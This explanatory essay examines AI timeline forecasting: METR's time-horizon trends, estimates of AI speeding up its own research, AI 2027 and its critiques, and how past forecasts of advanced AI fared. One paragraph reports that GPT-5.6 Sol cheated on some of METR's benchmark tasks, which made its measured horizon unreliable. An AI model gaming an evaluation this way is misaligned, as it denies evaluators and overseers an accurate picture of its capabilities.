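In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR dropped the brain altogether and measured what AI could do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they timed skilled people on a set of software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

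*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) had a horizon of about 50 minutes. The leading model's horizon had doubled about every seven months.

To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose a horizon that would count as advanced AI. A popular choice is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes log₂ 167, or 7.4, doublings. That is 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, and 30 months if each takes four. The choice of target is a guess, but a wrong guess changes the date fairly little. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the horizon at which AI could seriously start improving itself somewhere between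 a few weeks and a few months. Three months is about two doublings more than three weeks, so choosing one end of that range over the other moves the date by 8 to 14 months.

The doubling time is harder to settle, because it depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend with 228 tasks instead of 170. The last column below extends each trend to 167 hours, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes.

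| Models included | Doubling time | A 167-hour horizon would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

The same organisation's data thus give dates seventeen months apart. The first row assumes one long exponential, and the last assumes that the trend bent upwards in 2024. The reason for the bend is that developers had begun using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason at length before answering. This could be a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend.

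In August 2025, there was only weak evidence that the horizon was growing faster than its long-run trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and described progress as somewhat faster than before but not much faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains Cotra's forecast of the horizon for the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her median to 24 in case the faster rate was real, with a range from 15 to 40.

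METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, going from 40 hours to 167 would take about two more doublings, or a little over seven months, so models would reach 167-hour tasks in the summer of 2027.

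A 50% success rate is a low standard for real work. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% success therefore delays a forecast by about two and a half doublings, which is ten months if the horizon doubles every four months and seventeen if it doubles every seven. If METR's curve also held at very high success rates, GPT-5's horizon at 99% would be about 30 seconds. That is about eight doublings below the 50% figure, or 33 months at the four-month rate. Employers may not need 99% if they can check the work cheaply, but an AI left to run a laboratory might.

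METR also knows least about the long tasks. In the January 2026 suite, 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people's times differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take four to eight months. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish faster, but the re-analysis couldn't test for this bias.

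Cheating makes the problem worse. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June 2026 to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than four doublings above the lowest, so the choice of scoring rule alone would move a forecast date by well over a year.

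Another dispute is whether each doubling represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time they take humans. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes the trend since 2023 look somewhat steeper than it should. This effect can't explain the fast doublings of 2026, when horizons were already many hours long.

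The biggest extrapolation is from METR's tasks to all other work. An automatic check can score most of the software tasks, and developers can use similar checks to train models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if the horizon trend is real, it could give the wrong date for AI that does a researcher's whole job, because nobody yet knows how quickly the models' judgement is improving.

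### When AI speeds up its own development

The methods so far all treat the pace of progress as something that people set from outside. If AI does part of the research, each improvement can bring the next one forward. A simple way to include this is to measure the remaining progress in years at the old pace and divide by a speed-up factor, which may itself grow. Suppose four years of old-pace progress remain:

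| Speed-up from AI | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 48 months |
| 1.7 times, constant | 28 months |
| 1.7 times, doubling with every two years' worth of progress | 15 months |
| 1.7 times, doubling with every year's worth of progress | 10 months |

Researchers can try to measure today's speed-up, but they can only guess how it will grow, and that guess shortens the estimate from 28 months to 10.

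*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made this kind of feedback famous. Part of the forecast behind it extended METR's time horizon until AI could do the work of the best programmers, and sped up progress along the way to reflect AI's help. In some versions of the calculation, each doubling of the horizon also took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is

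4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore goes to infinity in under four years.

In June 2025 a blogger known as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which mainly criticised this curve. Since all the doublings fit into 45 months, it hardly matters whether AI starts with a horizon of one hour or one second. The date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction in each later one, and titotal found no good theoretical grounds for the 10%, nor good evidence for it in METR's data. Titotal also pointed out that a graph the AI 2027 authors had circulated showed a different curve from the one in their model.

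Eli Lifland replied for the forecasters and accepted some of the criticisms, and the team revised the model. But he defended the idea that the curve bends upwards. An AI that can do any task a person can, however long the task takes, has an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible, the horizon can't keep a fixed doubling time until that AI arrives. He also thought that going from one-year to two-year tasks should be easier than going from one-week to two-week tasks, because it takes few new skills.

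That is a reasonable argument that the curve will bend at some point. It doesn't show that the bend had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should be 10% quicker than the last, and the date depended on those two assumptions. Titotal made the stronger case about the model, even if progress later turned out to be fast.

In December 2025 the group replaced its old model with the AI Futures Model, which represents the research process in more detail, including how well AI chooses experiments ("research taste"). At first the new model predicted fully automated coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Less than a year later, METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic suggested that the assumed speedup had been too low.

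METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct published evidence on the speed-up. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

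Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and METR says much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration was due to AI, since it can't observe the same company working without AI.

Lifland and colleagues used these figures to derive the 1.7-fold speed-up that moved their forecasts to 2027. Their post uses several methods to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers.

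| Method | Date | Includes further speed-up from AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 | No |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of general capability | July or December 2027 | No explicit loop |
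| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 | Yes |

Most of the dates rest on evidence from one company, and three depend on METR's estimate or on reports by Anthropic's own staff, so their apparent agreement does not come from several independent methods. The February date in the last row is weaker still, because it comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model and that may have the right speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. They said they could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed.

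Even if AI progress is fast now, it may not run away later. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI does more research work, the extra work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort makes AI more capable. Let *r* be the size of each further improvement relative to the one that led to it. If *r* is 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain and then fades. If *r* is 0.9, it multiplies the gain by ten before fading. If *r* is 1 or more, nothing in the loop itself stops the improvements.

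Tom Davidson, who has built models of this process since 2023, thinks METR's report greatly strengthens the case for the first step, the early automation of AI research. He thinks it only moderately strengthens the case for the second, an explosion after that automation, because research also requires experiments, which need computing power. A twofold speed-up shows that a shortage of computing power doesn't make AI's help useless, but it could still start to limit progress at a fourfold or tenfold speed-up.

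*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is relevant to that shortage of computing power, because an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. The study used eight open-ended AI research tasks. Either Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or a human expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 experts, Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power, and AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that carried over to whole research programmes, scarce computing power would slow them much less. But Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the problems, and METR's staff found that models did badly when they had to come up with a useful evaluation themselves.

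Google DeepMind's experience in October differed from Anthropic's. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) later reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. His interview was published on 29 November.

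Both accounts could be true, since AI can contribute a lot to a steady rate of progress if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find. Things may also have changed in the weeks between them. But the October report gave measurements, while the interview gave an executive's impression, so the report deserves more weight on whether DeepMind had sped up by then. Anthropic may simply be ahead. Either way, the evidence doesn't support applying Anthropic's twofold figure to the whole industry.

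### Measurements, guesses and money

The methods differ in which inputs anyone has measured. Every one of them also needs somebody to go on paying for the computers.

| Method | Measured | Guessed | Assumption about money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain hardware | Speed and price of computers | The brain's operations per second, and when the software will be ready | Chipmakers keep investing in faster chips |
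| Biological anchors | Past training runs and computing prices | Which anchor applies, and how fast algorithms will improve | Spending on one training run can rise to 1% of a large country's GDP |
| Time horizon | Success on tasks, and human times for some of them | The target horizon, and whether other work follows the same trend | Training budgets keep growing as they did while the trend formed |
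| Feedback from AI | The present speed-up, roughly and mostly at one company | How the speed-up will grow, and when computing power will limit it | Companies keep buying computers and nobody deliberately slows down |

Cotra's method includes an explicit assumption about spending, which a reader can change. The same assumption is easy to miss in a time-horizon forecast because money doesn't appear in the formula. Developers achieved the doublings in time horizon while rapidly increasing the computing power they used. DeepMind credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to extra computing power and organisational investment.

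Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the forecast would slip if computing power stopped growing. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with about 3.6-fold coming from more computing power and 3-fold from better algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 46% of that growth. If time horizons follow effective compute, and algorithms kept improving at the same rate with no growth in computing power, time horizons would double every 7.8 months instead of every 3.6. The two doublings from a working week to a working month would then take 16 months instead of seven, moving the forecast from the summer of 2027 to the spring of 2028. The real delay would probably be longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

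## How have forecasts of advanced AI turned out?

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when advanced AI would arrive. For most of that time, their best-known mistakes were predicting it too soon. Since about 2022, most forecasters have instead predicted it too late, and some of the best-informed have done so more than once.

### The early misses

Herbert Simon, whose ten-year forecast for computer chess took forty years to come true, wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. He reprinted the claim in a 1965 book, so his deadline was either 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either date.

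Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy and read them in context, thinks people exaggerate Simon's forecast. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the work in which they had a comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting human-level AI. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do every job. Simon's forecast of who would do which work was modest, but he also wrote that machines would be technically capable of all of it, which was wrong.

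The mathematician I. J. Good kept revising his date for a machine able to design better machines. In 1959 he guessed it would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he said 1978, and by 1970 he had moved to 1994, give or take ten years. Unusually, he made the 1959 guess conditional on somebody building such a machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. People who quote him usually leave out this condition.

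The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

Most researchers in the field were less optimistic than the people who made these forecasts. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on or near AI. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. By most definitions, no such computer existed when the 50 years ended in 2022, so the largest group was right.

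### Always twenty years away?

Some data support the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 dated the arrival of AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern.

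They also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts they could check, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had shown no visible advantage over non-experts in forecasting human-level AI. They gave the plausible explanation that experts tend to do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback, whereas no forecaster had ever seen human-level AI arrive.

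Their sample was narrower than it looks, however. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts derived from the same collection and found that 46 came from three groups: five from early AI scientists, 18 from futurists who mostly knew each other from mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The searchers found only three forecasts from between 1971 and 1992, when few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. So "always" is wrong, and the cluster at about twenty years may partly reflect whom the searchers knew.

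Some forecasts can be right even if forecasters always predict the same interval. Someone who predicted advanced AI in "16 to 25 years" in 1960 expected it between 1976 and 1985, and was wrong. The same prediction made in 2011 gives 2027 to 2036, which many forecasters now think is too late.

### Better at computers than at minds

Forecasts of computing power have a better record than forecasts of what people would do with it. In the table, "input" marks forecasts about hardware and "capability" marks forecasts about what AI can do.

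| Forecaster and year | Kind | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | Input | Fastest supercomputer reaches 10¹⁴ operations a second in 2004–2008 | Met in 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Input | It reaches 10¹⁷ in 2015–2024 | Met in 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Input | $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ a second in the 2020s | Roughly met in 2025 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Input | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ a second by about 2020 | Missed by a factor of 50 to 400 |
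| Legg, 2009 | Input | Fastest supercomputer reaches about 10¹⁸ by 2020 | Two years late |
| Vinge, 1993 | Capability | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Capability | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Short version passed, long version open |
| Legg, 2011 | Capability | An impressive "proto-AGI" by the end of 2019 | Late |
| Legg, 2009 | Capability | Human-level AGI, most likely in 2025 | Open |

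Moravec's forecast holds only on a favourable reading. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card that performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second and has a list price of $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, but that price doesn't include the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's miss is clearer. The best consumer card of 2020 performed about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second and cost $1,500, so it delivered about 400 times less computing per dollar than he forecast. Counting the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI can use reduces the shortfall to about 50 times.

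Capability forecasts are harder to score because the forecasters didn't define clearly what would count. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, but almost any sceptic would have predicted that too. He also wrote that people would have the means to create such an intelligence within thirty years, by 2023, which was probably too early.

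Kurzweil predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested GPT-4.5 by having people chat with it and with a human for five minutes, then decide which was the human. When the researchers had told the model to adopt a persona, people chose it 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires a computer to pass two-hour interviews with expert judges. Passing a five-minute test is much weaker evidence than passing those interviews would be that a machine can do everything a person can.

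When predictions are loosely worded, their measured accuracy also depends on who judges them. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book as one of five case studies. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged a little over 40% of the book's predictions for 2009 to be true or nearly true, while Kurzweil's own count was 86%. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that forecasters in old exercises were often vague and rarely stated how confident they were, and that there was no simple method to compare their forecasts with.

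### Shane Legg's long forecast

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009) that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for the past decade. He then gave a fuller forecast, with 2025 as the most likely year, a mean of 2028 and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036.

Legg's 2028 date was the mean of his forecast, though people often quote it as the median. In 2011 he described the forecast as a log-normal curve, which has a long right tail that pulls the mean later than the median. Measured from the start of 2010, the mode is 15 years away and the mean 18, which puts the median at about 17 years, or the end of 2026. So roughly half of the forecast's probability has now passed.

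Legg himself says AGI hasn't arrived. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he now defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reported on 25 November 2026 that he provisionally put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%.

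This forecast is much bolder than the one he made seventeen years ago, though the two look alike. On the old curve, if AGI hadn't come by the end of 2026, the chance of its coming in 2027 would be only about 13%. Either he has become much more confident because of what he has seen, or he is now forecasting something easier, or both. The target may have changed because the 2009 post was about "roughly human level AGI", and it didn't make clear which of his two later definitions that meant.

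His intermediate forecast was more specific. At the end of 2011, he expected that within eight years a system would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, and would also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate programs could do most of this. The first well-known attempt to combine many of these abilities in one neural network was DeepMind's own Gato, in 2022, which could chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but couldn't process sound.

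### Forecasts that were too slow

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar 2023) describes a four-month tournament on long-term risks that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events over months or a few years. The rest were experts on the risks. Some questions were about near-term AI, including whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

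OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had systems that reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute's review that year gave the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
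| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. If the questions had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 of getting all four results. But every question depended on how fast language models improved, so the four misses were closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The tournament also ended just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By July 2026 two Chinese companies had reported perfect scores at that year's olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

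Better-informed forecasters kept underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many forecasts, including those Todd made in August 2025 as a member of the institute's expert panel, with eighteen months of results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
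| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most of the panel: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's. He thinks he went wrong partly because nobody could tell in early 2025 whether the previous year's faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends.

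His other explanation is that, on the early part of a typical benchmark curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to convert a score *s* to its log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and extend a straight line. The best FrontierMath score went from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later. Extending a line through those two scores by nine months gives 91%, close to the 94% that AI reached. But OpenAI's o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and a line from there gives only 55%, so the starting point mattered at least as much as the choice of curve.

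The biggest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven that carry a $1 million Millennium Prize, was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

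### Not everyone, and not always

Forecasters haven't always erred in this direction, though. Researchers in the 2016 survey underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, they expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, but Asterisk counted that as still undone in 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected too much progress.

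Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group that did much better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, most recruited through X and a newsletter about AI, forecast the year-end values of several measures. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
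| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were about right on the benchmarks, but revenue was nearly twice what they expected, and public concern was less than a third of what they expected. Even people who expected enormous change underestimated how much customers would pay for AI. Part of the revenue error arose because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that a correct figure would have raised an optimistic forecast only to about $19 billion.

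A group of enthusiasts was bound to look good in a year when AI advanced quickly, so their success doesn't show that they would have noticed a slowdown. Ajeya Cotra ranked third among the 421 forecasters, yet METR's November figure for the longest time horizon, about a working week, was at the very top of Cotra's range for the end of 2026.

### How *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is a single detailed story, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts. In the story, agents score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in the middle of 2025, but the real score was still below 81% at the end of that year. Its revenue forecast was too low. The leading company in the story has revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, whereas Todd puts Anthropic's annual rate that month at about $65 billion.

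The AI Futures Project estimates, in a figure Todd cites, that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an AI that programs better than the best people, which the scenario places in March 2027, would arrive between about June 2027 and the start of 2028. The project chose the scenario as the most likely single path, but its median dates were later, so progress has probably been faster than its median forecasts implied.

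That is a good record over eighteen months. But nobody can yet score the story's most important claims, which are about what happens after AI takes over AI research.

### Has it arrived?

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than almost everyone forecast. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with unreleased Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had used it as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict, because solving it would take insight rather than steady work. They suggested its age was a hint that a solution wasn't close.

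djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best year had four. Nor does AI seem to succeed mainly by finding counterexamples, as one might expect from a machine that can try many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade.

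Most AI attempts at math problems still fail. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and that its October release covered 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of most of the rest. Each result used about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000, and at that cost a 9% success rate is enough to transform a field.

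But someone other than the AI chose the 4,000 problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that the Singularity hasn't come because human researchers still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. The same sentence says that "the threshold has clearly been crossed" but doesn't define the threshold. METR's November tests point to a similar gap, since the models did badly at inventing useful evaluations. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he was sure that some uses would follow once people, or AI, understood the new ideas.

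So whether advanced AI has arrived depends on the test:

| What would count | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Passing for human in a five-minute chat | Done in 2025 |
| Solving famous problems that had defeated the best mathematicians | Done in 2026 |
| Legg's minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people do | Not yet, according to Legg |
| Hassabis's AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | Not yet, according to Hassabis |
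| Doing every task better and more cheaply than people, as in the researcher surveys | No, since it includes physical work |

The order in which AI gained its abilities would have surprised most of the forecasters. Simon, Good and Minsky all expected machines to reach ordinary competence before genius, or at about the same time. Instead, AI has proved theorems that no human could while still failing at some things an office worker does daily. As a result, a definition of advanced AI based on its best performance and one based on its weakest skill now give arrival dates several years apart.

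Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that in 2026 Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, expected AGI in two to three years and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. In this especially demanding test, developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system could pass this test but fail Legg's, or vice versa. Legg proposes trying a system on all the typical human tasks, then giving teams of people months, with full access to its workings, to find anything it can't do.

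Legg's test also gives sceptics a way to show him what a system can't do. In 2009 he predicted that sceptics would deny AGI had arrived when it did, so without an agreed test he could count a denial as confirmation.

### Right for the right reasons?

If AGI arrives before 2030, Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg will all look prescient. Their reasons deserve a separate score.

Moravec estimated that the brain runs at 10¹⁴ instructions a second. At that speed, 32 years of learning, or about 10⁹ seconds, takes about 10²³ operations. OpenAI used about that much to train GPT-3 in 2020 and, by outside estimates, roughly 200 times as much for GPT-4, and neither could replace a person in most jobs. On that evidence he set the requirement far too low, at least for the methods that developers have used, which made his date too early. He also assumed a machine costing $1,000, which made his date too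 late, since developers have been willing to spend far more. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. Kurzweil's errors about the price of computing and the budget also shifted his date in opposite directions.

Legg's reasons held up somewhat better. He argued that the brain's use of reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, was a strong hint to AI designers, and developers now rely on it heavily. He also guessed that powerful generative models would be able to do the job of the brain's cortex within about ten years, and GPT-2 appeared in 2019. But today's language models aren't based on the methods he listed, such as deep belief networks and slow feature analysis. He also thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, but much of the later progress came from buying vastly more of it.

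*AI 2027* has a smaller version of the same problem, because its capability forecasts were slightly too high and its revenue forecasts were far too low. If money pays for computing and computing drives capability, then forecasting too little revenue should have led it to forecast too little capability. It must have been wrong about something else as well, perhaps how much money AI companies need for a given advance. Fast progress also doesn't vindicate the curve that titotal criticised, because a plain exponential with a short doubling time fits eighteen months of fast progress about as well.

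Some forecasters will also be right by luck. Suppose the 62 expert dates in Armstrong and Sotala's collection were spread evenly over the 130 years from 1970 to 2100. Whenever AI arrived in that period, about three of the dates would fall within three and a half years of it, and journalists would seek out those three forecasters for new predictions.

A single arrival date is weak evidence about a forecaster's skill, even if the forecaster gave a probability for each year. Legg gave 2028 a probability of about 6%, while a forecast spread evenly over a century would give it 1%. AGI arriving in 2028 would therefore be about six times as likely under Legg's forecast as under the even one. A reader who had thought there was a 9% chance that Legg's method was better should then raise that to about 37%.

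Short-term forecasts can be checked sooner, but they can't yet be used to judge forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Among Epoch AI's 421 forecasters, those who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 did very slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, a difference that could easily be chance. Two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do everything, because they disagree about how much the benchmarks leave out.

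## Would the arrival of one technology bring the other?

Forecasters usually gave AI and molecular manufacturing separate dates, although several expected each to help bring about the other. If an AI better than any human researcher could quickly design a nanofactory, anyone sure that such an AI is coming has some reason to be sure of nanofactories too. That reason is stronger if more of the remaining difficulty could be solved by thinking.

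### What each might do for the other

In 1986 Drexler expected each technology to help bring about the other. He was impressed by EURISKO, a program that improved its own rules of thumb and had invented new electronic devices. Its programmer, Douglas Lenat, had also used it to win a national war-game championship two years running. Drexler thought that later programs of this kind would design molecular machines and so "speed the assembler breakthrough", without needing to hold a conversation or think like people.

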